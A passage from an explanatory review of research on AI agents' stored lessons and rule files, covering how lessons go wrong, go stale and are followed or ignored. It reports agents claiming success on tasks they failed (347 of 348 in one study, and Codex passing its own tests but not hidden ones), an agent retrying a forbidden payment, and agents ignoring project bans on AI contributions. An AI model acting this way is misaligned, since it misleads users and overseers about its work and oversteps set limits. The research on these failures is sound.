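Huang and colleagues also showed agents a run containing a failure and later put them in a position to make the same kind of mistake. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat 48.5% of the time when the model's reflection had been fully correct and 37.3% of the time otherwise. They did worst when the reflection had found the right step but not the right diagnosis. Of the 745 reflections that found the right step, 363 also had the right diagnosis. Taking those out of the group's overall success rate leaves about 21% for the other 382, compared with 39.6% for reflections that hadn't found the step.

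This suggests that a report that names the right command but gives the wrong reason may be a poor basis for a rule. It doesn't prove that a half-right reflection is harmful, since some mistakes may be both hard to diagnose and hard to avoid.

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write programs that solve optimisation problems by a prescribed method. After a failure, the model either started afresh or wrote a diagnosis and then tried again with that diagnosis and its old code. Retries succeeded 66% of the time with the diagnosis and old code, and 39% of the time when the model started afresh.

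The quality of the feedback made a large difference. The next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when another model had read the code and named the defect, but in 25 of 64 when the feedback showed only that the solution wasn't good enough.

In one problem, Claude Sonnet 5 had to cut ordered pieces from as few lengths of stock as possible. Its program found a plan that used 87 lengths and labelled it optimal. The plan was optimal, but the program had shown only that it was the best combination of the cutting patterns generated so far. After the judge pointed this out, Claude added a check against a lower bound that holds for every possible pattern. In all ten attempts where it started afresh, Claude made the same unproven claim.

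These results support the idea that specific feedback produces better lessons, with some reservations. A named defect may simply be easier to fix than a poor solution. Claude Sonnet 5 also made 92 of the 96 unproven claims of this kind. If Cheng and colleagues count those as passes, the advantage of reflection after one retry shrinks from 27 to 8 out of 972 cases. In the 41 successes, the judge had supplied the diagnosis, so the figure of 25 out of 64 is the better guide to what models can work out for themselves.

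### Keeping the run behind the lesson

A harness can at least keep the evidence for a diagnosis that may be wrong. Du describes a proposal to make agents cite specific past events for every reflection so that a person can audit it. Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, which lets the agent do the auditing. It links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full transcript. Lee and colleagues prompt the agent to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

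They tested it on eight sets of tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The average score was 79.5 with no memory, between 80.3 and 81.7 with three earlier methods including ExpeL, 87.0 with WikiTrace's lessons alone, and 90.2 with the links as well. (On ALFWorld, the model scored about 94% without any memory, so the game that made Reflexion's name now leaves little room for lessons to help.)

Lee and colleagues also looked at 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times out of three without memory. A model judge traced 184 of them (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of those, the item was wrong, and in most of the others the agent had misapplied a sound one. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 cases, some of which may be due to chance.

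On a set of Minecraft crafting tasks and a set of science experiments, lessons from failed runs improved scores more than lessons from successful runs did, but they were also riskier. Without links to the evidence, they made agents fail over 9% of the tasks the agents could normally solve. Adding the links reduced that to 7.1% for crafting and 8.9% for science. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a method that works. An agent with only the lessons followed it and failed, while an agent with the links opened the record of a successful run, saw the method working and used it.

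A developer could do something similar in a rule file by noting which session and step led to each rule, but would also have to save the transcript before the harness deletes it.

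## How stored lessons age and spread errors

A lesson rarely stays as the agent first wrote it. The harness may merge it with other lessons or shorten it to save space. It may also supply the lesson for a task that only looks similar to the original one. The agent may then write new lessons from runs that followed the old one, so an error can remain in them after the original lesson is deleted.

### A wrong rule that creates its own evidence

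The agent in the ten-step sales example read day-first dates as month-first, and its script skipped any date it couldn't read. Suppose it had also saved a rule. (This continuation is invented too.)

| Month | What happens | What memory holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May | The agent saves "Sales files put the month first" | Rule 1 |
| June | The agent follows rule 1 and misreads the new file. Nobody compares the totals with the ledger, so the harness records a success | Rule 1, June record |
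| July | A model reads the June record and writes "Read dates month-first and skip damaged rows" | Rules 1 and 2, June record |
| August | The developer notices that rule 1 is false and deletes it | Rule 2, June record |

The June run seems to confirm rule 1, because the agent followed it and nobody complained. Even if the developer deletes rule 2 as well, a model could infer it again from the June record.

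Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and write it as a chain:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

A stored rule that contains an error influences a run. The record of that run joins the records that a model reads, and the model writes a new rule with the same error.

A false or incomplete lesson can also cause errors when agents retrieve it, even if no later lessons are based on it. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the user's projects with more than 100 stars on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The correct answer was "N/A", and the model that wrote the lesson could see that answer. The model advised returning "N/A" if no project passed the threshold, but did not explain how to check. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" in all eight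 attempts at each, although matching projects existed. After the developers hid the answer from the model and excluded lucky successes, the new lesson included instructions for sorting the projects by stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded.

An agent can also store an error by defending it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and saves advice to reorder them and try again.

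To measure the effect of such lessons, they selected retail tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson that annotators had confirmed was wrong. In 60 runs per condition, the agent repeated the mistake 50% of the time with the original lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with it corrected. The wrong lesson therefore made the mistake more common, but the agent often made it without the lesson too. Correcting the lesson may have worked better than removing it because the agent needed the information. In *StateWise* (2026), removing corrupted memory records similarly reduced the harm the agent did but left it without information it needed to finish the task.

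### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory. Three open-weight models worked on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and was tested on separate tasks after each round. The table gives the final success rate, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

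| Memory design | What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory memory | Records of past runs and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Abstraction memory | Rules, summaries and skills that a model wrote from the records | 49.0% |
| Joint memory | Both | 49.3% |
| Anti-Persistence | Records only. A model may write guidance for the current task, which the harness then discards | 59.9% |

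Anti-Persistence, the paper's own design, had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark when the comparison also included Reflexion, ExpeL and two other agents. The two exceptions were both with Gemma-4-31B, where Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld (98.0% against 97.3%) and joint memory did better on ScienceWorld (56.3% against 54.1%). With Llama-4-Scout, Anti-Persistence led by only one point on WebShop.

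Anti-Persistence also learns from past results how to choose among four ways of using its records, so discarding rules may not explain its whole advantage. A closer comparison changed only whether the agent stored its guidance for later. Storing it lowered the success rate in all four combinations tested, from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama on ALFWorld but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is good evidence that keeping the rules hurt these agents, though the rules may have been sound but irrelevant to later tasks.

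The evidence that errors spread from one rule to another is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, rules that a model had written from runs influenced by a flagged rule were more likely than other rules to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

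Hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If agents retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, those rules and their descendants will all be flagged, even if every one is true. The study also does not report how many rules each group contained, and Wang and colleagues did not recheck the totals against the original logs.

A separate test measured the direct effect of incorrect stored skills on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen succeeded on 23% of the tasks with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. With incorrect skills, it completed about one fewer task than with none.

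### Deleting what an error left behind

To remove an error completely, a harness has to keep a record of what was derived from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, when a memory is deleted or corrected, withdraws everything derived from it and then rebuilds whatever the remaining sources support. Exposure to invalid memories ranged from 69.8% to 94.3% in systems without this kind of repair, and fell to zero with it.

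That result depends on a complete record of which memories influenced which. *MemTX* (2026), a similar system, can't repair a memory if nobody recorded where it came from. In the sales example, the harness would need a log showing that rule 1 was in the agent's context during the June run.

Someone can also search the notes for the error. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that kept notes while playing a building game. One agent had wrongly noted that it had to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The search would be harder if a later note based on the belief used different words.

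But errors don't always build up. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from a store of records and added their answers to it, with no deletions. Runs tended to end with a store that was either mostly true or almost entirely false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended in between. The experiment used artificial facts and retrieved records at random, so it doesn't show how often real memories go wrong.

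One safeguard in that experiment backfired because it admitted new records only if they agreed with those already in the store, most of which were false. In the sales example, the same check would accept rule 2 because rule 2 agrees with rule 1 and the June record.

### What repeated rewriting loses

Memory consolidation turns many records into a smaller set of general lessons. In many systems, a model revises the existing lessons after each new run. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the records are good and only the rewriting can introduce errors.

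They took 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which a solver has to work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all of them without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, either all at once or with an update after each puzzle. With the all-at-once memory, it still solved every puzzle. With the continuously updated memory, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6% by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but that is roughly the success rate.)

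Some decline is likely when researchers select puzzles that a model has just solved, because luck plays a part in the first result. But the all-at-once memory showed no decline on the same puzzles. In ten repeats with 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, only slightly lower after one round of updates (55.1%), and 38.5% after ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could see or do when it updated its memory. The table shows its accuracy after 400 updates.

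| What the model could do in each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting gained 6.8 percentage points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. This suggests that seeing the old lessons did more damage than rewriting, which the paper calls the most damaging single step. The model seems to have carried errors from its old lessons into new ones, even without a run in between.

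Lessons went wrong when the model combined puzzles that needed different solutions, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to a few examples. In a WebShop memory, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying the product. Removing the procedure raised the success rate.

The problem was milder in stronger agents. Four recent models that could freely inspect, revise and delete their memory all improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Comparing the last score with the highest one exaggerates the decline, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Claude Sonnet 5 declined from its peak but still finished at 48%, above its 40% without memory.

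Zhang and colleagues conclude that keeping raw records is the safer default. On AppWorld and ALFWorld, agents that received all the records did better than agents with written lessons in 25 of 28 comparisons. When a model could choose between keeping records and writing lessons, it mostly kept records, and did better than when it had to write lessons every time. But records take up far more space than lessons, and an agent that works for months can't reread everything. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

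Written lessons can help whether they are kept in full or condensed, but condensing them can lose much of the benefit. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 9.5 percentage points from 191 guidelines drawn from its own runs, but only 2.9 after a model condensed them into 12. Most of the lost guidelines were each based on a single event, as incident lessons usually are, and a summariser can easily discard such guidelines as unimportant.

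*Let Them Sleep* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach and also reports gains. Its system turns each group of similar failures into one rule and deletes the original records. Each rule then loses weight over time unless new events support it:

$$P_{\text{eff}}(t) = P_0 \cdot \delta^{\lfloor (t - t_0)/W \rfloor}$$

The system gives the rule a starting weight, multiplies that weight by a constant below 1 after every set number of steps, and retires the rule once the weight falls below a threshold. This would eventually remove a false rule that nothing supports, but it could also remove a sound rule about a rare disaster. With the original records gone, nobody could check whether the rule was sound.

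### When the environment changes

A lesson can be correct when an agent writes it and become false later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with small simulated calendar, task-list and mail services. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting by listing the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field `guests` without announcing the change. The agent receives a new tool description that lists `guests`, but it writes `attendees` again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and saves a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting.

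Six models did such tasks with no experience, experience of the current version, or experience of the other version. When the documentation didn't fully explain the service, they succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, but those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. They reported success in 347 of their 348 failures.

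The main reason was that experienced agents stopped checking the documentation. When it was complete, at most 6% of them searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was current. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

Written notes had the same problem, though less severely. Outdated experience lowered agents' performance by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when they relied on notes or saved scripts. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value. These notes came from successful tasks, but an incident lesson such as "Use `attendees`, because `guests` loses the participants" could become outdated in the same way.

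Studies of agent memory can miss this failure if researchers write the agent's history themselves. Agents given a hand-written history succeeded on 88% of tasks after a change, compared with 46% of tasks for agents that had done the earlier task themselves. The hand-written history included a step that read back the saved event to confirm it. Agents copied that step along with the outdated call, so 84% of them read back their own result and could catch the error, compared with 30% of agents with their own history. When Xu and colleagues removed the step, success fell to 58%, so the check accounts for 30 of the 42 percentage points between the two kinds of history.

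A notice that the service had changed barely helped, raising success to 50%. Telling agents to check the documentation worked almost every time if the instruction came with the task and the documentation contained the answer, but success stayed at 25% if the answer was missing. Telling agents to read back their results raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

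The services were small and each changed in only one way, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. The models also differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result without being told to and nearly always recovered.

### Why rule files keep growing

Developers seldom remove outdated rules one at a time from files such as CLAUDE.md. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public code repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its lifetime. Outside mass rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit (saved change).

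The average is high because some files grew enormously. The median file grew by about 35% up to its first mass rewrite, or over its whole history if it had none. The number of instructions fell in 26.6% of repositories with more than one version of a file. Many of the instructions were ordinary preferences unrelated to past failures.

People or agents deleted 40,355 instructions individually, about 16% of the total. Mass rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75% of a file's instructions, deleted twice as many. The 52 files with enough history on both sides of a rewrite grew by 2.8% per commit before it and resumed growing at 4.8% afterwards.

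Old instructions were less likely to be deleted than new ones. In Chakrabarti's model, the chance of deletion halves about every three commits, and nearly three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually. He argues that people forget why they added a rule and are then afraid to remove it. This is supported by the finding that the people who wrote an instruction deleted it 1.33 times as often as other people did.

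Another possible explanation is that useful rules survive while bad ones disappear early. A model of this kind that Chakrabarti tested fitted the data much worse than his own by one method but only somewhat worse by another, so this effect could still be part of the explanation.

To find out whether a rule is still needed, someone would have to compare the agent's work with and without it. Chakrabarti measures a rule's contribution to a requirement by the difference

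$$P(\text{met with the whole file}) - P(\text{met with the rule removed})$$

where $P$ is the agent's chance of meeting the requirement, averaged over the tasks to which it applies. A rule is unnecessary if its contribution isn't positive for any requirement.

Overlapping rules complicate this test. If a file contains both "Look inside a folder before deleting it" and "List the files before any deletion", removing either one may change nothing because the other still works, but removing both could bring the failure back. The median file in the study had 39 instructions, which can be kept or removed in about 550 billion combinations. Chakrabarti concludes that a full audit isn't feasible.

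A developer can avoid trying every combination by removing one rule at a time and testing after each removal. This would take at most 39 rounds and would catch the overlap, though it might not find the shortest possible file. Getting suitable tests is harder, because few teams keep a set of tasks that would trigger every old mistake. A rule that works also prevents the failures that would show it is needed.

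Chakrabarti proposes recording the reason for each rule in a comment that people and agents maintaining the file can read, but the working agent can't. Only 0.9% of the instructions he traced included a reason. In an artificial test, a model maintained a set of instructions while learning hidden requirements from limited feedback. After 51 rounds, its file was 211.3% longer than a reference version when comments weren't used and 1.4% longer when they were. The working agent met 44% of the hidden requirements either way.

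The benefit in real repositories is less clear. Chakrabarti had a model reconstruct the reasons for rules in 11 projects as comments and then prune the files. Agents followed 42.1% of the tested instructions with the original files, 37.6% with files pruned without the comments, and 44.2% with files pruned using them. The comments seem to have helped mainly by preventing harmful deletions, since pruning with them was only slightly better than leaving the files alone.

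A comment can also preserve a wrong diagnosis. If the comment on the rule "Look inside a folder before deleting it" listed the similar names of `output` and `outputs` as the only cause, a developer who later renamed the folders might delete the rule and leave the outdated README in place. If the comment described what the agent deleted and linked to the saved log, the developer could check the diagnosis before deleting the rule.

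## Whether agents follow stored rules

A correct, current rule still has to change what the agent does. Suppose CLAUDE.md contains the rule from the invented deletion case, "look inside a folder before deleting it". In a later session, the harness has to put the rule in the model's context (loading). The model then has to recognize that the rule applies to its next step (recognition). This is easy with a plain delete command but harder with a clean-up script that happens to empty a folder. Finally, the model has to list the folder's contents before sending the command (action).

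The chance that the agent follows the rule on one occasion is the product of the chances at each stage:

$$P(\text{followed}) = P(\text{loaded}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{loaded}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{recognised})$$

If these chances were 90%, 80% and 75% (the numbers are invented), the agent would follow the rule only 54% of the time, even though each stage usually succeeds. In a session with three deletions, the harness loads the rule once, but the model has to recognise and act on it three times. If those occasions are independent, the chance of following the rule every time is $0.9 \times (0.8 \times 0.75)^3 \approx 0.19$. A study that scores whole sessions will therefore report lower compliance than one that scores single occasions, even if the agents behave identically.

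### Rules that nobody opens

Many open-source projects either ban contributions made with AI or require contributors to disclose the AI, run certain checks or leave critical steps to a person. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents 106 issues to fix in 49 projects with such rules. The agents opened the policy file in only 12 of the 347 runs on projects where the harness did not load the relevant rule automatically. Of the 248 violations in those 347 runs, 242 came from runs in which the agent never opened the file.

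The agents hardly ever opened the policy files, yet GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of the runs where that rule applied, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 4%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have run the checks mostly by default. High compliance is weak evidence that a rule works unless someone has also measured what the agent does without it.

Without help, no agent refused to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions (118 runs), and none left a human-only step to a person (37 runs). Yang and colleagues then copied the relevant clause into a file that the harness always supplies, so agents didn't have to load it themselves. Disclosure rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't improve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only GPT-5.5 refused banned work, in 3 of 30 runs.

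The agents that broke a rule in the unaided runs also got one message naming the clause and asking them to fix the submission. That brought compliance with required checks to at least 90% for every agent. The best result for bans was 7 refusals in 30 runs, by Sonnet 4.6. (The paper's abstract says that agents never refused under any condition, but its detailed results include these exceptions.)

Many incident lessons also require restraint, such as the rule about asking before bulk operations that Summer Yue's agent reportedly saved. But the comparison may be too pessimistic, because a project's ban conflicts with the user's request to fix the issue, whereas a user who stores "ask before deleting" wants the agent to stop.

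### Recognising when a rule applies

A memory system that searches for text resembling the current request will miss some rules. A rule to include "USD" next to amounts doesn't resemble a question about a company called Beta, and other rules depend on something the agent learns only halfway through a task. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, built a system to handle both cases. A model turns users' corrections and the agent's own failed tool calls into short directives, and identifies the point in the old run where each directive would have prevented the mistake. When a later run reaches a similar point, the system supplies the directive.

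The test used 71 scenarios in which the agent learned a lesson from work on one company and then had to apply it to another. Average compliance was 10% with no memory, 55% when the agent received excerpts from the old sessions, and 95% with the directives, which took up about a tenth as much space as the excerpts. The results were similar with five other models.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that agents follow directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. That is plausible, but the 40-point difference between the two systems doesn't isolate this effect. The systems also differed in how they stored information, how they resolved conflicts and when they supplied rules, and the study didn't test these differences separately. The same team built the benchmark and all five versions of the system.

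Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, isolated the effect of wording much better. They added one rule to the real rule files of 86 coding tasks, requiring the comment `# @tracked` in every Python function the agent added or changed. They tested four phrasings of the rule and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

| Phrasing | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
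|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition: never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four phrasings apply on the same occasions, yet the first three models followed the conditional one less often than either direct one. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule makes the agent first judge whether its own action meets the condition. This is a problem for incident lessons, which are often conditional. However, the study used only one sentence for each phrasing, so some of the differences may come from those particular sentences. The prohibition is also in effect an instruction to add something,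 so its low scores are little evidence of how well agents follow a simple ban such as "never delete `outputs`".

Giving a reason for a rule hurt Sonnet 5, helped gpt-oss-120b and made no real difference to Opus 5. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that adding a one-sentence justification to each directive never helped and sometimes hurt slightly. They attribute this to models evaluating the reason and then overriding the rule. Chakrabarti's proposal to record reasons in comments that the working agent can't see would avoid this risk.

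Removing irrelevant rules helps a little. *TellOnce* (2026), which describes a system that learns rules from users' corrections, reports that giving agents only the rules relevant to the task, instead of every stored rule, reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

### From knowing to acting

A model can have information available and still not use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested this with 1,000 user preferences and 16 memory systems. They tested each preference in two separate sessions. In one, the user asked about it directly, for example whether they had any seasonal allergies. In the other, the user set a task where it mattered but didn't mention it, such as planning a spring picnic. The utilisation rate is the share of recalled preferences that the model also took into account:

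$$\text{Utilisation} = \frac{N_{\text{recalled and used}}}{N_{\text{recalled}}}$$

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole conversation history in its context, used about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini used 16.3% with the whole history and 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. Rates were lowest for preferences about health and therapy, which can do the most harm when ignored.

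Some models had the whole history in context both times, so a failure to load stored information can't explain the gap in their results. The test doesn't show whether they failed to see that the allergy was relevant or saw it and ignored it. A model also has to work out what to do with a stored preference, while a rule such as "look inside a folder before deleting it" specifies the action. Agents may therefore act on rules more often than on preferences.

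McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a rule that requires almost no judgment about when it applies. Claude Code had to begin every new or changed function with a marker comment, similar to the one in the wording study. In sessions without the rule, none of 1,669 functions had the marker, so its appearance in sessions with the rule can be attributed to the rule.

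Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the rule file from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position in it, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by at least ten to one. The evidence is weaker for position and the number of files, where the study only failed to find an effect.

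This is some reassurance for developers whose rule files keep growing, but the extra lines were ordinary project guidance, not old incident lessons, some of which might be outdated or false. In a long file, a single simple rule may also be easier to follow than one that applies once a month.

The kind of task affected compliance more than the file did. Compliance differed by 26.2 percentage points between restructuring an existing sidebar and building a new analytics page.

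### Decay within a session

McMillan also found that compliance fell during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that marks its first function 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) would mark its eleventh about 83% of the time (odds of $9 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 5.1$ to 1).

The actual decline was less regular than this calculation suggests. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it was detectable in only two of the three tasks with many functions. McMillan had not predicted the pattern but noticed it during the analysis. Agents may also write different kinds of function later in a task, such as small helpers, which could account for some of the decline.

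*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audited a GPT-4o agent that guided people through career reflection in a randomised trial, and found a similar fall in compliance. The agent's instructions limited replies to two sentences. Early in a session, 82% of replies met the limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. Session length may not be the only cause, because the activities differed in difficulty and the agent did worst on one that required several detailed plans.

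An incident rule may first become relevant hundreds of steps into a session, after the harness has compacted the context several times. McMillan's sessions had a median of 14 turns, so they don't show how often agents still follow a rule at that point.

### Always or never

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found that agents in real projects usually followed a given instruction either every time it applied or never. They wrote scripts to check individual instructions in rule files against the commits that agents then made, and obtained results for 2,053 instructions. Mean compliance was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% in some relevant commits but not others.

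The small number of relevant commits per instruction exaggerates the split. The median instruction had three, and about a quarter had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

The scripts also made errors, and only 71.3% of the 94 that were manually checked implemented the instruction correctly. Faulty scripts typically treated an example in the rule as a requirement and so counted too many violations. Others reported compliance by default when they found nothing to check. Some instructions may therefore have been recorded as "never followed" because the script was faulty. Voria and colleagues also had no comparison without the rule files, so agents may have done what the "always followed" instructions required even without them.

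The split is still a useful warning for a developer who has written a new rule after an incident. If it holds for such rules, an agent that ignores a rule the first time may well always ignore it, so one early test may be more informative than an average from other projects.

### Rules about manner

"Be more careful with deletions" is a rule about manner, as were several of the instructions in the career-reflection trial. The agent was told to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns, compared with 1.1% in an earlier study without that instruction. It was also told not to be overly agreeable, yet it validated people in 51.7% of turns, or roughly a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded.

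The agent did better with rules that anyone can check by counting. It met the two-sentence limit in 72% of replies and used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the rules it followed were the ones that were easy to check.

The agent also broke some countable rules. In the earlier study, it was supposed to ask one question at a time, but about 40% of its turns contained several. It was supposed to get at least 15 responses from each participant per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. The trial didn't assign types of rule at random, and a rule such as "challenge gently" may also conflict with how developers trained the model to behave. Current models may do better than GPT-4o. Even so, a developer can check by counting whether an agent followed a countable rule, but would have to read and judge many conversations to check "be careful".

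*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) similarly reports that a software team's agents followed specific rules more reliably than general ones. The team moved from broad rules to precise ones over time, so other changes during that period could have contributed to the difference.

### When following the rule causes the failure

Following stored rules can make an agent's work worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rule file and scored their work with hidden tests. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One told agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the other told them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

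In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete with all of its own tests passing, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The 11 steps came from only four small projects, and Dhuri ran each condition once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The study also tested whether the file kept agents from taking forbidden actions, but the agents attempted these too rarely to tell.

*ZORO* (2026), which describes a tool for making coding agents follow rules, reports that agents tended to follow rules "to the letter" and miss what the user meant. For example, an agent could obey "look inside a folder before deleting it" by listing the files and then deleting them without considering what they were.

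### Adding an executable check

An executable check should be a stronger fix than a written rule, according to the hospital reviewers' ranking. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns rule files into such checks. The system splits a file into separate rules and has a model write code to check each one. Some checks intercept shell commands, so an agent that tries a forbidden build command gets an error naming the rule and, where possible, an alternative. Others search the program's code for banned patterns or forbidden links between its parts.

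Sharma tested it on 300 real bugs from 12 Python projects. One agent had only the rule file. A second also got written feedback from a model that reviewed its work, and a third got feedback from the checks. The second and third had up to five rounds to make corrections.

| Condition | Final changes with no violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rule file and a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
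| Rule file and executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The increase from 67.0% to 88.3% probably overstates the benefit, because the checks that guided the third agent also scored all three. People who reviewed a sample of the violations the checks found in existing code agreed with 82.8% of them. A mistaken check would lower the score of an agent that had never seen it, while the third agent could change its code to satisfy the check. The rise in fixed bugs is more convincing because it was measured by separate tests.

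The checks eliminated violations involving commands and program structure, and the remaining violations all concerned code style. This is encouraging for preventing incidents, since deleting a folder takes a command. But the result applies only to the commands that the checks cover. A check on the `rm` command would not stop a Python script from deleting the same folder.

Other studies find that checking helps. *ZORO*'s full system raised compliance from 35% to 87% for rules about how to work, and from 59% to 75% for rules about how to write code. In *TellOnce*, checking the agent's work and intervening after violations reduced the violation rate on one benchmark from 84.7% to 68.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and by about 15 percentage points for two other models. Many violations remained, so the benefit of an automatic check depends on how much it covers and how the agent responds to it.

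Checks can also miss forbidden commands or block acceptable actions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, describes a guard in his own project that blocked `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes. The guard missed the same command when another option came before `reset`, and it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. *ContextCov* deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly. If a file specifies one package manager, the system blocks the others everywhere, even where the developer never meant the rule to apply.

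### Lessons that code can't enforce

Code can enforce a rule only if it can check whether the agent complied. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from rule files and obtained scripts that passed their tests for 4,123 of them, or about 28%. Some of the others were vague, and some were clear but following them left no evidence in the finished files. For instance, finished code doesn't show whether an agent followed the instruction to "run the linter", a tool that looks for errors in code. A harness that logs the agent's actions could check that instruction, so the enforceable share of incident rules could be higher than 28%.

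Rules that depend on what the code means are harder to check automatically. Microsoft's rule file for its code editor prohibits agents from directly changing another component's stored settings. A program can find the lines that read or write settings, but deciding which component owns those settings may require understanding the code. *ContextCov* gives such rules to a model, which issues a warning and doesn't block the change. Relying on a model brings back some of the uncertainty that the check was meant to remove.

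The lessons from the earlier invented cases fall on both sides:

| Lesson | What code can enforce | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Look inside a folder before deleting it | The agent lists the contents first | Whether it understands that the files matter |
| Don't trust an outdated README | The agent gets a warning if the README is older than the folders it describes | Whether the relevant line is wrong |
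| Investigate totals that don't match the ledger | The agent can't finish while they differ | Whether "rounding" is a good explanation |
| Be more careful with deletions | Nothing, until someone specifies an action | Everything |

A developer can often enforce a cruder rule instead, such as requiring approval for every deletion outside the folder for compiled files. That rule would have protected the sensor data without requiring any understanding of what the data was. But someone has to answer the approval requests, including the many harmless ones.

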